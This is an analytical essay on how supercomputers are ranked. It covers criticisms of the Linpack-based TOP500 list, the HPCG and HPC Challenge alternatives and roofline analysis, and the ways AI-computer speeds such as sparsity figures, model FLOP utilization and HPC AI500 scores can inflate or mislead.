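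Kramer was too optimistic when he told an audience later that month that this version could have been first "for at least several cycles". Blue Waters had a peak of roughly 12 petaflop/s at the time, so this version would have had 36 to 48. At the 65 percent efficiency of Titan, the GPU machine that led the November 2012 list, it would have scored about 23 to 31 petaflop/s. That would have easily beaten Titan's 17.6 but not the 33.9 that Tianhe-2 reached in June 2013. The owners would probably have compromised the machine to hold first place for only six months.

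Kramer also objected that the list gives no prices, so readers can't tell a good design from a large budget. He proposed that every entry include at least an estimated cost, as the NAS Parallel Benchmarks once required. This seems a sound way to measure value, and rough figures would be enough to separate machines that differ several-fold in price. The TOP500 still doesn't publish costs. Kramer also wanted the list to exclude machines not yet in full service, which would have kept out early entries such as Aurora's in 2023.

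Kramer's proposals for a better score were less convincing. One was a weighted combination of arithmetic, memory traffic and network traffic, with weights of 1, 10 and 100 to compensate for how much slower memory and networks are. Those weights would decide many of the rankings, and different scientists would want different weights. His other suggestion was to publish several measurements, as a consumer magazine might, and let readers build their own ranking, which would avoid this problem.

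Defenders of Linpack reply that it is cheap, gives results that can be compared across machines, and is a good stress test. HPL is free and has run on almost every machine. Dice's *Alternative to Top500 List in the Works* (2013) reports that the Blue Waters alternative, a set of 12 complete applications, still had licensing problems to solve before others could use it. In insideHPC's *Breshears* (2012), Clay Breshears of Intel warned that a rival list would not be accepted at first.

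Kramer disputed that Linpack took little computing time. A run on a NERSC machine with 39,000 cores took 17 to 20 hours, a site might need five to ten runs to get a good one, and he expected a single run on Blue Waters to last several days. The formula for run length supports his argument, since it gives about 43 hours if the matrix filled 80 percent of Blue Waters' memory and the machine sustained 8 petaflop/s. He estimated that entering the partly built machine in the June 2012 list would have taken up 4 to 8 percent of its useful time.

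This objection is weaker for a machine like JUPITER, whose exascale run took only about two hours. In 2012 Linpack took longest on machines with plenty of memory, which were the ones Kramer wanted centres to buy.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about using Linpack as a stress test. Kramer's team ran HPL on Blue Waters and knew where it would have ranked, but refused to reveal the score. In insideHPC's *How to Measure a Supercomputer's Speed* (2015), he calls Linpack "useful as a diagnostic". He objects to using it to rank and choose machines.

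### Has the list distorted purchases?

Kramer wrote that centres had repeatedly sacrificed memory and storage for a higher rank, and that some of the machines were very large, but he named none of them. His one worked example is a design that Blue Waters' owners rejected. He was in a good position to hear about such decisions, so his account deserves some weight, but it doesn't show how common these decisions were.

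The list gives buyers an incentive to skimp on memory, but a falling ratio of memory to arithmetic would not prove that they responded to it. Memory has improved more slowly than processors throughout the computer industry, including in machines that nobody enters for the list. Better evidence would be a tender in which the buyer required a minimum rank or Linpack score and accepted less memory to get it, or a comparison of listed machines with unlisted ones of the same age, price and purpose.

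The TOP500's influence on speeches and national targets is well documented, and Aurora's contract shows that a speed target can be written into a machine's specification. The claim that pursuing a high rank has made many machines worse for science is plausible, but the evidence so far is mainly testimony.

### Do listed machines raise research output?

A high rank might be worth paying for if the machines behind it produce more research. Apon, Ngo and colleagues (2010), in *High Performance Computing Instrumentation and Research Productivity in U.S. Universities*, examined 204 American institutions, about half of which had appeared on the TOP500. They added up each one's results from 1993 to 2007 and calculated these correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none:

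| | NSF funding | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lists on which the university appeared | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Total of rank points (500 for first place, 1 for last) | 0.65 | 0.26 |

Being on the list was at least as good a predictor as ranking high on it. If the relationship is causal, a university would benefit more from having a listed machine for many years than from having a very fast one briefly.

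But large, rich universities have more of everything, including computers. To reduce this problem, Apon and colleagues also compared each university with its own average over time. These are the estimated changes for one more appearance on the list:

| | NSF funding | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Same year | +$2.4 million | +60 |
| One year later | −$1.3 million (not significant) | +13 (not significant) |
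| Two years later | −$3.1 million | −63 |

The paper concludes that the benefits are real but fade quickly, so universities should keep investing. The estimates only weakly support that advice. For a university that stays at the higher level, the three effects add up to about $2 million less NSF funding a year and ten more publications, though both totals may be indistinguishable from zero.

The gain in the first year may also arise because the NSF helps pay for university supercomputers. A grant to buy one can put a university on the list and raise its NSF funding at the same time, even if the machine never produces a result. The study used student numbers to correct for the influence of funding and publications on each other, but this does not correct for grants that lead to computers. Hiring many new scientists could also increase a university's funding, publications and computing at the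 same time.

A second study by Apon's group, in 2015, compared how efficiently universities with and without such machines produced research in each field. HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) reports that chemistry departments with access to one were twice as efficient as those without, and civil engineering departments 35 percent more efficient. Physics and evolutionary biology gained less. The study found no benefit in computer science, economics or English, and mixed results in biology.

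English departments at these universities had no similar advantage, which makes general wealth a less likely explanation for the gains in chemistry, since wealth should have helped both departments. But a university with outstanding chemists is also more likely to buy a supercomputer for them, so the strength in chemistry may have come first.

Both studies use the TOP500 to identify which universities had a large computer, so a university whose only large computer was missing from the list, as Blue Waters was, would count as having none. Neither study tests whether Linpack speed matters for research.

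### The list as a statistical record

Apon and colleagues used the TOP500 because no other data set showed where the fastest computers were. Dongarra and Simon recall in *High performance computing in the U.S. in 1995* that before 1993 even the number of supercomputers in each country was hard to establish, and that only a few analysts followed the press releases of dozens of manufacturers. Kramer thought the list had little historical value because figures for government spending and chip density would show much the same trends, but those figures would not show which institution had which machine, or when.

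This value depends on keeping the test the same, which also makes Linpack a poor guide to current workloads. The lists of the first 27 years cover 10,709 different machines, or about 190 new ones per list. The November 2026 list has only 27 new machines, a striking drop. Owners may be keeping their computers longer or submitting fewer of their new ones, and the list alone is not enough to tell which.

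## Where Linpack scores and real workloads differ

Memory speed limits many scientific programs much more than it limits the Linpack benchmark. Two machines with the same Linpack score can therefore run a climate model at quite different speeds.

### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, proposed a simple way to work out whether arithmetic or memory limits a program. Their model needs two figures for the processor: its peak arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth, which is the number of bytes that memory can deliver per second. For the program, it needs only the arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. The attainable speed is the smaller of two limits:

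**attainable speed = min(peak speed, bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)**

El Capitan uses AMD's MI300A chip. AMD gives it a peak of 122.6 teraflop/s for FP64 matrix arithmetic and a bandwidth of 5.3 terabytes per second. Suppose a program multiplies a sparse matrix, in which almost all the entries are zero, by a list of numbers. It stores only the non-zero entries, each of which takes up 8 bytes for the value and usually 4 for the column number. The program multiplies each value by a number from the list and adds the result to a running total:

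- It performs 2 operations for every 12 bytes, so its arithmetic intensity is about 0.17.
- Memory allows at most 5.3 × 2/12, or 0.88 teraflop/s.
- This is 0.7 percent of the chip's matrix peak.

The chip's general-purpose units, which would normally do this calculation, have a peak of 61.3 teraflop/s, but the program could reach only 1.4 percent of that. Adding arithmetic units would not make the program faster.

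To reach the matrix peak, a program needs at least 23 operations per byte (122.6 / 5.3). HPL manages this easily, with 64 operations per byte for blocks that are 512 wide. Williams and colleagues give much lower figures for four common scientific calculations, and these set the following limits on an MI300A:

| Calculation | Operations per byte | Limit (teraflop/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse matrix times a list of numbers | 0.17–0.25 | 0.9–1.3 |
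| Updating each point of a 3D grid from its neighbours | 0.33–0.50 | 1.7–2.7 |
| Flow of a magnetised fluid | 0.70–1.07 | 3.7–5.7 |
| 3D Fourier transform | 1.09–1.64 | 5.8–8.7 |

These intensities date from 2008, and modern chips' larger caches (small, fast memories) would raise some of them. But even the Fourier transform would need more than ten times its listed intensity to reach the matrix peak.

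Real chips fall short of both theoretical limits. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) reports 3.26 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 69.4 teraflop/s for FP64 matrix multiplication on one MI300A. At these rates, the sparse calculation could reach 0.54 teraflop/s, or 0.8 percent of the matrix speed, which is about the same gap as the theoretical limits give.

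The measured 69.4 teraflop/s is also higher than the TOP500's "theoretical maximum", or Rpeak. El Capitan's core count corresponds to about 45,000 chips, so its Rpeak is 62.7 teraflop/s per chip. That figure evidently includes the general-purpose units and the CPU cores but not the faster matrix units. If Rpeak used the matrix figure, El Capitan's Linpack efficiency would be about 33 percent instead of 64.

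The gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed has grown over decades. Williams and colleagues compare a two-core AMD processor with its four-core successor, which fitted the same socket and so had the same peak memory bandwidth. Peak arithmetic speed more than quadrupled, but a program with fewer than one operation per byte of memory traffic gained nothing. Dongarra, Luszczek and Heroux point out in slides for a 2013 conference that Linpack comes from a time when arithmetic was slow compared with moving data.

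The original LINPACK program did only about 0.125 operations per byte, close to the figure for a sparse matrix. In this respect, the 1979 table was a better guide to memory-limited programs than HPL is now.

### Why Dongarra and Heroux proposed HPCG

In June 2013, Jack Dongarra, one of the TOP500's editors, and Michael Heroux called for a second ranking in *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems*. They wrote that in the early 1990s HPL had ranked machines much as real applications did, but that its relevance as a stand-in for those applications had since become "very low".

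Dongarra and Heroux were mainly concerned about programs that solve differential equations, such as simulations of fluids or heat, which do few calculations on each number they load and often jump around in memory. They warned that designing a machine for HPL could lead to choices that were wrong for such programs, and they expected the problem to get worse on the way to exascale. William Kramer had made much the same complaint seven months earlier when discussing Blue Waters.

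Each of the Titan supercomputer's 18,688 nodes had a CPU with 32 gigabytes of memory and a GPU with 6. During the Linpack run, the GPUs did all the floating-point arithmetic and held all the data, leaving about 84 percent of the machine's memory unused. By contrast, a scientific program newly moved to Titan would typically run on the CPUs and use the GPUs only for selected calculations.

Dongarra and Heroux set two requirements for a new test. It should rank machines by how well they run real applications, and tuning a machine for it should make those applications faster. They promised to check the ranking against a set of applications, but in 2013 they had no results.

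### What HPCG computes

The High Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) solves a sparse system of equations. Each unknown belongs to a point on a three-dimensional grid, and its equation involves only that point and its immediate neighbours. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a run on a Japanese AI cluster that solved for 55.9 billion unknowns, using a matrix with 1.51 trillion non-zero entries, or 27 per equation. The run used 40 terabytes of memory. A dense matrix of the same width would need about 25 billion terabytes.

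HPCG uses the conjugate gradient method, which starts from a guess and improves it step by step. Take the equations 2x + y = 3 and x + 2y = 0:

1. Start with x = 0 and y = 0. The left-hand sides fall short by 3 and 0, so move in the direction (3, 0).
2. Calculate the best distance to move, which here is half of that direction. The new guess is (1.5, 0), and the equations now miss by 0 and −1.5.
3. Combine this new error with a quarter of the old direction to get (0.75, −1.5). The quarter comes from the ratio of the squared errors, 2.25 / 9, and it keeps the next move from undoing the last one.
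4. Move two thirds of the way in this direction. The new guess is (2, −1), which is the exact answer.

With billions of unknowns, the method takes many steps. Each step multiplies the sparse matrix by a list of numbers and adds up products over all the unknowns to find the distance and direction to move. No processor can continue until all have contributed to the sum, so a slow network delays the whole machine.

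HPCG also makes a rough correction at each step, which reduces the number of steps needed. The correction adjusts the unknowns in order, fitting each one to its own equation using the values just calculated for earlier unknowns. This sequence is hard to divide among thousands of arithmetic units. Programmers can reorder the unknowns into groups to process in parallel, but the method then needs more steps, and HPCG lowers the score to account for them. On SAKURAONE this deduction lowered the speed from 437 to 405 teraflop/s, and the official score was 396.

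HPCG's rules require 64-bit arithmetic throughout and a run of at least half an hour. They forbid data compression and any storage format that works only for the benchmark's own matrix. For example, the matrix's non-zero entries lie on a few diagonals, so a program that stored them by diagonal would not need their column numbers and would move less data than most real programs could. These rules are closer than any of HPL's to SPEC's ban on benchmark-specific optimizations.

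### How the two rankings compare

TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists the ten highest scores in June 2026. Speeds are in petaflop/s:

| System | HPL rank | HPCG rank | HPL | HPCG | HPCG as share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 1 | 1 | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 2 | 2 | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku | 9 | 3 | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |
| Frontier | 3 | 4 | 1,353 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
| HPC7 | 6 | 5 | 572 | 5.95 | 1.0% |
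| Aurora | 4 | 6 | 1,012 | 5.61 | 0.6% |
| LUMI | 11 | 7 | 380 | 4.59 | 1.2% |
| CHIE-4 | 21 | 8 | 135 | 3.76 | 2.8% |
| Alps | 10 | 9 | 435 | 3.67 | 0.8% |
| Leonardo | 12 | 10 | 241 | 3.11 | 1.3% |

In November 2026, LineShine and El Capitan still held the first two places on HPCG, with unchanged scores (Ma, 2026, *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*).

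The same machines rank first and second on HPL (the Linpack benchmark) and HPCG, but Fugaku rises from ninth on HPL to third on HPCG. It beats Frontier on HPCG even though Frontier is three times as fast on HPL. Each of Fugaku's processors has about one terabyte per second of memory bandwidth and a peak speed of only 3.4 teraflop/s, so a program needs just over three operations per byte to reach that peak. Aurora drops from fourth on HPL to sixth on HPCG, behind a machine with little more than half its HPL score.

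Some of the movement between the HPL and HPCG rankings comes from missing entries. JUPITER, fifth on HPL, has no HPCG score. Alps uses the same NVIDIA chips, and if JUPITER matched Alps's HPCG-to-HPL ratio of 0.8 percent, it would reach about 8.4 petaflop/s on HPCG and take fifth place from HPC7.

A high ratio of HPCG to HPL doesn't always indicate good design, because slow FP64 arithmetic also raises the ratio. The Japanese machine CHIE-4 has the second-highest ratio in the table partly because its B200 GPUs have much less FP64 hardware than the previous generation.

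Cozma concludes from LineShine's HPCG score that the machine is not just a "LINPACK-special", unlike earlier Chinese machines. The score is strong evidence that LineShine's fast memory works well, but each processor has only 32 gigabytes of it, with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. The other 256 gigabytes are ordinary DDR5, which is much slower.

HPL can use the slow memory without losing much speed. LineShine's Linpack matrix filled 11.3 petabytes, nearly eight times the capacity of all its fast memory. HPCG can't use the slow memory this way because it moves 12 bytes for every two operations. At that rate, LineShine's score requires about 2.9 terabytes per second for each processor, so the HPCG run probably stayed within each processor's 32 gigabytes of fast memory.

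Under HPCG's rules, the data should fill at least a quarter of main memory, which would be 72 gigabytes per processor if both the fast and the slower memory counted. The owners may have counted only the fast memory. Under the same rules, main memory may need a clearer definition as new kinds of memory appear. A sparse problem too big for the fast memory would probably run at a much lower speed than the machine's HPCG score.

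HPCG is also an imperfect proxy for scientific applications. *Shifting sands of hardware and software in exascale quantum mechanical simulations* (2024) treats HPL and HPCG as reasonable upper and lower bounds on performance, but says that neither reflects the complexity of real applications. Some of those applications have come close to one exaflop/s, which no machine could approach on HPCG. The two scores give a buyer a range, but on most of the leading machines the HPL score is about a hundred times the HPCG score.

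### How much science uses matrix multiplication

Linpack would be a good guide if scientific programs spent most of their time multiplying dense matrices. *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing* (Domke, Vatai and colleagues, 2020) examines whether they do, to help decide whether processors for science should include special circuits for the task.

A year of records from Japan's K computer covers 487,563 program runs and 543 million node-hours (one node working for one hour). Programs that contained a matrix multiplication routine accounted for 53 percent of the node-hours for which this information was available. But the records don't show how long each program spent in the routine, or whether it used the routine at all.

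To measure the time, Domke and colleagues ran 77 benchmarks on a machine with two Intel processors. The set included HPL and HPCG, small programs that American and Japanese laboratories use to represent their workloads, and three SPEC collections. Only ten of the 77 multiplied dense matrices or used libraries for dense linear algebra. These spent the largest shares of their running time on matrix multiplication:

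| Benchmark | Field | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| HPL | Dense linear equations | 77% |
| Laghos | Physics | 41% |
| milc | Particle physics | 40% |
| dmilc | Particle physics | 36% |
| NTChem | Chemistry | 26% |

The average over all 77 was 3.5 percent, or about 2.5 percent without HPL.

This average weights every benchmark equally, although some matter much more to science than others. The SPEC collections, for example, include a compiler and a chess program. Domke and colleagues therefore also weighted the results by the mix of fields using particular machines. With the K computer's mix, hardware that multiplied matrices four times as fast would have saved 5.3 percent of the node-hours, and infinitely fast hardware only 7.1 percent. For Argonne's machines, the fourfold speed-up would have saved 11.5 percent.

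Even these estimates depend heavily on which programs represent each field. Materials science took up 45 percent of the K computer's time, and Domke and colleagues represented it with three programs that barely multiply matrices. Quantum-mechanical programs for materials often spend much of their time on matrix multiplication, so the true saving could have been considerably larger. It would still have been far below the 58 percent of running time that HPL would save with the same hardware, because HPL spends 77 percent of its time on matrix multiplication.

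Neural networks are closer to Linpack. On NVIDIA's V100 GPU, the language model BERT spent about half its time on the matrix units, and switching to lower precision with these units made it 3.4 times as fast. The same change typically made image-recognition networks about twice as fast. Matrix multiplication alone became 7.6 times as fast, so a benchmark that measured only matrix multiplication would have overstated the benefit even for neural networks.

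More recent estimates come from chip vendors, which have a commercial interest in the question. According to TechBriefly, AMD's Nicholas Malaya said in 2026 that emulated FP64, which speeds up only matrix multiplication, does little for 60 to 70 percent of scientific workloads. He said that most real workloads depend on the general-purpose units. His account fits Domke and colleagues' findings, but it is hard to reconcile with AMD's other claim that emulation suits less than 10 percent of workloads. The remaining 20 to 30 percent may be programs that would gain something, but not enough to justify the effort.

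NVIDIA's Dan Ernst replied that extra FLOP/s are often useless because memory bandwidth limits real programs. He is right about many programs, and the roofline model shows that his point also counts against AMD. A sparse matrix calculation that performs 0.17 operations per byte would gain nothing from the MI430X's additional native FP64 units unless the chip also had faster memory.

### Why HPL is still the main test

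HPC Challenge is the broadest of the alternatives. According to HPC Challenge's *FAQ*, it consists of seven tests:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| HPL | Speed of solving a dense linear system |
| DGEMM | Speed of FP64 matrix multiplication |
| STREAM | Memory bandwidth |
| RandomAccess | Updates per second at random places in memory |
| PTRANS | Speed of moving large blocks of data between processors |
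| FFT | Speed of a Fourier transform |
| b_eff | Delay and bandwidth of the network |

Entrants have to run all seven tests together, so they can't tune the machine differently for each one. They must first submit a run with the supplied program unchanged, and may then add an optimised run. HPL doesn't require an unchanged run, so its scores depend on both the quality of the machine and the skill of the people who tuned the software.

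HPC Challenge reports seven results without combining them into an overall score, so a machine can lead on one test and trail on another. A buyer can compare the results with the needs of particular programs, much as Kramer recommended. This makes HPC Challenge more informative than the TOP500, but much harder to summarize in a headline.

Graph500 differs most from Linpack. It measures how many connections per second a machine can follow through a huge network, a task with almost no floating-point arithmetic. The score is relevant to searching large collections of linked data, but it is a poor guide to how well a machine runs a weather model. Graph500 is therefore another specialised ranking, and it was slow to attract entries.

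HPCG has the advantages of a single score and the TOP500's support. It had 15 entries in June 2014 and more than 60 in November 2015, according to Sandia LabNews' *Benchmark developed by Mike Heroux gains adherents*. By November 2025 it had 129, or just over a quarter of the TOP500's systems, according to HPCG (2025). Switching to HPCG then would have forced the editors to shorten the list by almost three quarters.

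Owners may skip HPCG because a place on the TOP500 depends only on HPL, so an HPCG run brings little publicity unless the result is near the top. HPCG scores also look unflattering beside HPL scores. JUPITER could announce one exaflop/s on HPL, but its HPCG score would probably have been less than a hundredth of that. The effort of running HPCG is a less likely explanation. An official run can take half an hour, compared with several hours for HPL on LineShine. Owners do need well-tuned software to get a good score, but several manufacturers already have it.

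Dongarra and Heroux proposed HPCG as an alternative ranking of the same machines, not as a replacement for HPL, because they considered HPL's historical record and publicity value too important to give up. The TOP500's editors could still require an HPCG result for, say, the first 100 places. They might lose a few entries, but readers could then compare the leading machines on both tests.

Adding a companion test doesn't always bring a ranking closer to real work. SAKURAONE scored 340 petaflop/s on HPL-MxP, about 860 times its HPCG score. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* found that on the MI250X, the GPU in Frontier, AMD's version of HPL-MxP scales its matrix so that nearly all the 16-bit numbers are extremely small. The chip's matrix units treat such numbers as zero, so they were mostly multiplying zeros during the run.

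The answer still passed the accuracy check because the later corrections in 64-bit arithmetic made up for the missing work, taking four or five steps instead of three. The matrix is evidently so easy that most of the factorization is unnecessary. The tests ran on part of one GPU, and Frontier's official run may have used different software or scaling. But they show that arithmetic can count toward a benchmark score without contributing to a correct answer.

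### Does Linpack still measure general capacity?

The best remaining defence of HPL is that big machines tend to be fast at everything. Results from the ten machines with the highest HPCG scores partly support this. In 38 of the 45 possible pairs, the machine that is faster on HPL is also faster on HPCG.

All seven exceptions are among the 27 pairs whose HPL scores differ by a factor of 3.2 or less, so HPL misorders about a quarter of those pairs. It orders the other 18 correctly. The sample is small and leaves out machines whose owners never ran HPCG, so HPL could well misorder some pairs that differ by more than a factor of 3.2.

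The agreement is also weaker evidence in Linpack's favor than it seems, because almost any measure of a machine's size would produce it. TOP500 lists the power consumption of seven of these machines. Ranking the seven by power consumption puts 16 of the 21 pairs in the same order as HPCG, which measures speed on sparse equations. Ranking them by HPL puts 17 pairs in that order, only one more.

HPL can therefore distinguish machines of very different sizes. LineShine was more than 800 times as fast as the last machine on the June 2026 list, and no plausible workload would reverse that order. But the list gives every machine its own rank, even though many of the differences in speed are small. The first five machines were within a factor of 2.2 of each other, and the 238th was only 2.8 times as fast as the 500th.

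## Ranking AI computers by operations per second

The TOP500 ranks each machine by one official speed, its Linpack result. The speed of a computer built for AI can be reported in at least half a dozen ways, and its owner can choose which figure to announce.

### Eagle's many speeds

Eagle, a machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud, entered the TOP500 in third place in November 2023. It is now seventh with the same score, according to TOP500's *Microsoft Azure*. Lockwood reports that the Linpack run used 14,400 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs and took 1,950 seconds. The other rows below multiply the number of chips by the theoretical speeds that Lockwood lists for one H100:

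| Measure | One chip (teraflop/s) | 14,400 chips (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|
| HPL, measured | 39 | 0.56 |
| FP64, general-purpose units | 33.5 | 0.48 |
| FP64, Tensor Cores | 66.9 | 0.96 |
| BF16 | 989 | 14.2 |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 28.5 |
| FP8 with sparsity | 3,958 | 57.0 |

The highest figure is about 100 times the official score. TOP500 lists Eagle's theoretical peak (Rpeak) as 846.8 petaflop/s, or 58.8 teraflop/s per GPU, which matches neither FP64 specification. Lockwood calls Rpeak poorly defined because it depends on how the person running the benchmark interprets a chip's theoretical maximum. Eagle's listed core count rose from 1,123,200 to 2,073,600 after the first list, although its score stayed the same. The difference is exactly 66 cores per GPU, so someone probably started counting each GPU as 132 cores instead of 66.

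For someone who wants to train a language model, low-precision figures are much more useful than HPL scores. On HPL, Eagle is only 1.3 times as fast as Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs. In 8-bit arithmetic it is nearly seven times as fast, at 29 exaflop/s against 4.3, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

### How sparsity doubles the peak

The last row of the table depends on a feature called 2:4 sparsity. If at least two of every four neighbouring weights (the adjustable values in a neural network) are zero, the chip can skip the multiplications by zero. Suppose four weights are 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.4, and the inputs are 2, 5, 1 and 3. The chip stores only 0.9 and −0.4, along with their positions, and picks out the matching inputs:

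**0.9 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6**

This takes two multiplications, but the advertised speed gives credit for four. The TOP500 bans Strassen's method to prevent this kind of credit.

NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 teraflop/s in BF16 and 3,958 in FP8, each with an asterisk. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a guide for users of a German university cluster, explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that without sparsity the speeds are half as high. A reader who misses the asterisk will overestimate the chip's ordinary speed.

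Few users get the doubling, because a developer first has to set half the weights to zero without harming the model. Even then, only large matrix multiplications come close to twice the speed, as *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found on the H100's predecessor.

Training is harder still, for a reason that *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains. The zeros must lie along the direction in which the chip adds up products. Training also has a backward pass, which traces errors back through the network and uses the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. Every row of this matrix fits the pattern, but the first column has no zeros at all:

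```
3  1  0  0
2  0  5  0
4  0  0  1
6  2  0  0
```

The dense figure, which assumes no skipped zeros, is therefore the right peak for nearly all training.

### What share of the peak training reaches

Engineers compare a training run with the theoretical peak by calculating its model FLOP utilization (MFU). *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it like this:

**MFU = tokens per second × operations per token / peak operations per second**

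*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, each H100 sustained 430 teraflop/s in one configuration with 8,192 GPUs, or 43 percent of its BF16 peak. Utilization fell to 38 percent with 16,384 GPUs and much longer texts. At 40 percent utilization, Eagle would sustain about 5.7 exaflop/s in BF16, a tenth of its highest theoretical figure.

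Many runs do worse. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) found in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* that training on a group of NVIDIA's own clusters averaged about 20 percent over two weeks. They say engineers consider 35 to 50 percent healthy. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for the main part of training on B300 GPUs, or 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts. Beam uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it does less arithmetic per token than a conventional model of the same size.

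MFU looks like the AI equivalent of Linpack efficiency, but the operation count is less settled. HPL has one formula for everybody. In AI, each developer chooses a formula, and the choices matter:

- **Repeated work.** To save memory, a program may discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. MFU leaves out the repeated operations, while hardware utilization includes them. In a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips, cited in *MLSYSIM* (2026), the two figures were 46.2 and 57.8 percent.
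- **Attention.** This is the step that relates each token to the others. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), the count is 57.9 billion operations per token, of which attention makes up 22 percent. The Beam formula omits attention. Applied to the same run, it would turn an MFU of 50 percent into 39.
- **Precision.** *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* divides the speed of FP4 training by the BF16 peak. This is a fair way to show how much faster training has become, but the result could in principle exceed 100 percent.

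The operation count can also be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues describe a job on 288 GPUs with a reported MFU of 54 percent, which seemed to be one of the best at NVIDIA. Counters built into the chips showed 26 percent. The software had used an operation count that didn't fit the model's unusual design. Nobody seems to have been cheating, and NVIDIA had good reason to want accurate figures for its own machines.

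The chip counters avoid this problem by measuring how often the matrix units are busy and at what clock speed. But they have errors too, because they count repeated work and the zeros that software adds to make matrices fit the hardware. For large matrices of convenient sizes, this padding added as much as 9 percent to the count. Outsiders can't read these counters, so a published MFU is harder to check than a Linpack score.

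### How a headline figure grows

Suppose a company has 20,000 H100s at each of two sites and has ordered another 60,000. It could truthfully announce any of these speeds, as long as it labelled them properly:

| What the company counts | Exaflop/s |
|---|---|
| One site, BF16 | 19.8 |
| Both sites, BF16 | 39.6 |
| Both sites and the chips on order, BF16 | 98.9 |
| The same chips, FP8 | 197.9 |
| The same chips, FP8 with sparsity | 395.8 |

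The last figure is 20 times the first. A training run at one site would sustain 7.9 exaflop/s in BF16 at 40 percent utilization, which is a fiftieth of the last figure.

Adding up the operations per second of separate sites is sometimes reasonable. Answering a user's question takes only a few chips, so it hardly matters whether the rest are in the same building. But chips training a single large model have to exchange data constantly, so two distant sites may be much less useful than one site with the same total.

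Pilz and colleagues' study of AI supercomputers shows how much these choices could inflate a list. They began with 825 entries and excluded 113 as planned rather than operating, 92 as possible duplicates and 36 because the chips were not clearly in a single cluster. Further exclusions for size, type and uncertain evidence left 470. A ranking compiled from announcements without such checks would be badly wrong. That doesn't mean the owners exaggerated, since journalists also confuse plans with finished machines.

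On 22 June 2026, the day before LineShine debuted at the top of the TOP500 list, NVIDIA (2026) announced its Vera Rubin systems for science. It advertised more than 7 exaflops "of AI for science" and 5 petaflops of native FP64 in a rack of up to 144 GPUs. The subtitle said that this "packs TOP500 supercomputing in a single rack". The 7-exaflop figure is hard to interpret because the release doesn't specify its precision or whether it includes sparsity.

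The 7 exaflops must refer to FP4 precision. Uchino and colleagues put the FP8 speed of a Rubin GPU at 17.5 petaflop/s, or 2.5 exaflop/s for 144 GPUs, and doubling this for sparsity would still give only 5. NVIDIA specifies 50 petaflop/s per GPU for running finished models in FP4, which gives about 7 exaflop/s for 144 GPUs. For training in FP4, it specifies 35 petaflop/s per GPU, or 5 exaflop/s per rack.

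The comparison with the TOP500 is true only because of the rack's FP64 speed of 5 petaflop/s. At Eagle's Linpack efficiency of 66 percent, the rack would score about 3.3 petaflop/s, enough for a place in the lower half of the June 2026 list, where the minimum is 2.66. A reader who compared the rack's 7 exaflops with LineShine's 2.198 would conclude that a single rack was three times as fast as the fastest computer on the list. In FP64, the rack has less than a five-hundredth of LineShine's theoretical speed. NVIDIA deserves some credit for putting the FP64 figure in the same headline, since many announcements of AI machines omit it.

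### Two rankings modelled on the TOP500

The HPL-MxP ranking allows low-precision arithmetic, but its benchmark still solves linear equations. Around 2020, two groups in China proposed rankings based on training neural networks.

HPC AI500 came from researchers around the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its tasks include recognising images and finding extreme weather in climate data. The score, called Valid FLOPS, reduces the measured speed if the trained model misses an accuracy target:

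**Valid FLOPS = measured speed × (accuracy reached / target accuracy)ⁿ**

This is meant to stop entrants from gaining speed by using arithmetic too crude to train a good model. The exponent n sets the severity of the penalty. Suppose the target is 76 percent, machine A reaches it at 100 petaflop/s, and machine B uses lower precision to run at 130 petaflop/s but reaches only 72 percent. These are B's scores for different exponents:

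| n | Machine B's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 116.7 | B |
| 5 | 99.2 | A, narrowly |
| 10 | 75.7 | A |

HPL requires no such judgment, because an answer either passes or fails the accuracy check. Valid FLOPS also doesn't penalise wasted operations. Training on very large batches of examples keeps more chips busy but often takes more passes through the data. If two machines ran at the same speed but one needed twice as many operations to reach the target, it would take twice as long and get the same score.

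AIPerf, from Peng Cheng Laboratory, Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions, addresses a different weakness of AI tests. A fixed training task soon becomes too small for a growing machine, as Linpack's 100 equations did. AIPerf has the machine search automatically for good designs of image-recognition networks. A larger machine can train more candidates at once, so the work grows with the hardware, rather as HPL lets testers increase n, the number of equations, for a larger machine.

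The main score is the number of operations the networks require, calculated from their designs, divided by the time. Calculating the count this way prevents an entrant from earning credit for padding or repeated work. A second, "regulated" score also rewards accuracy:

**regulated score = −ln(error) × operations per second**

Reducing the error from 30 to 25 percent raises this score by 15 percent at the same speed. A test on 4,096 Huawei Ascend 910 chips reached 194.5 petaflop/s on the main measure.

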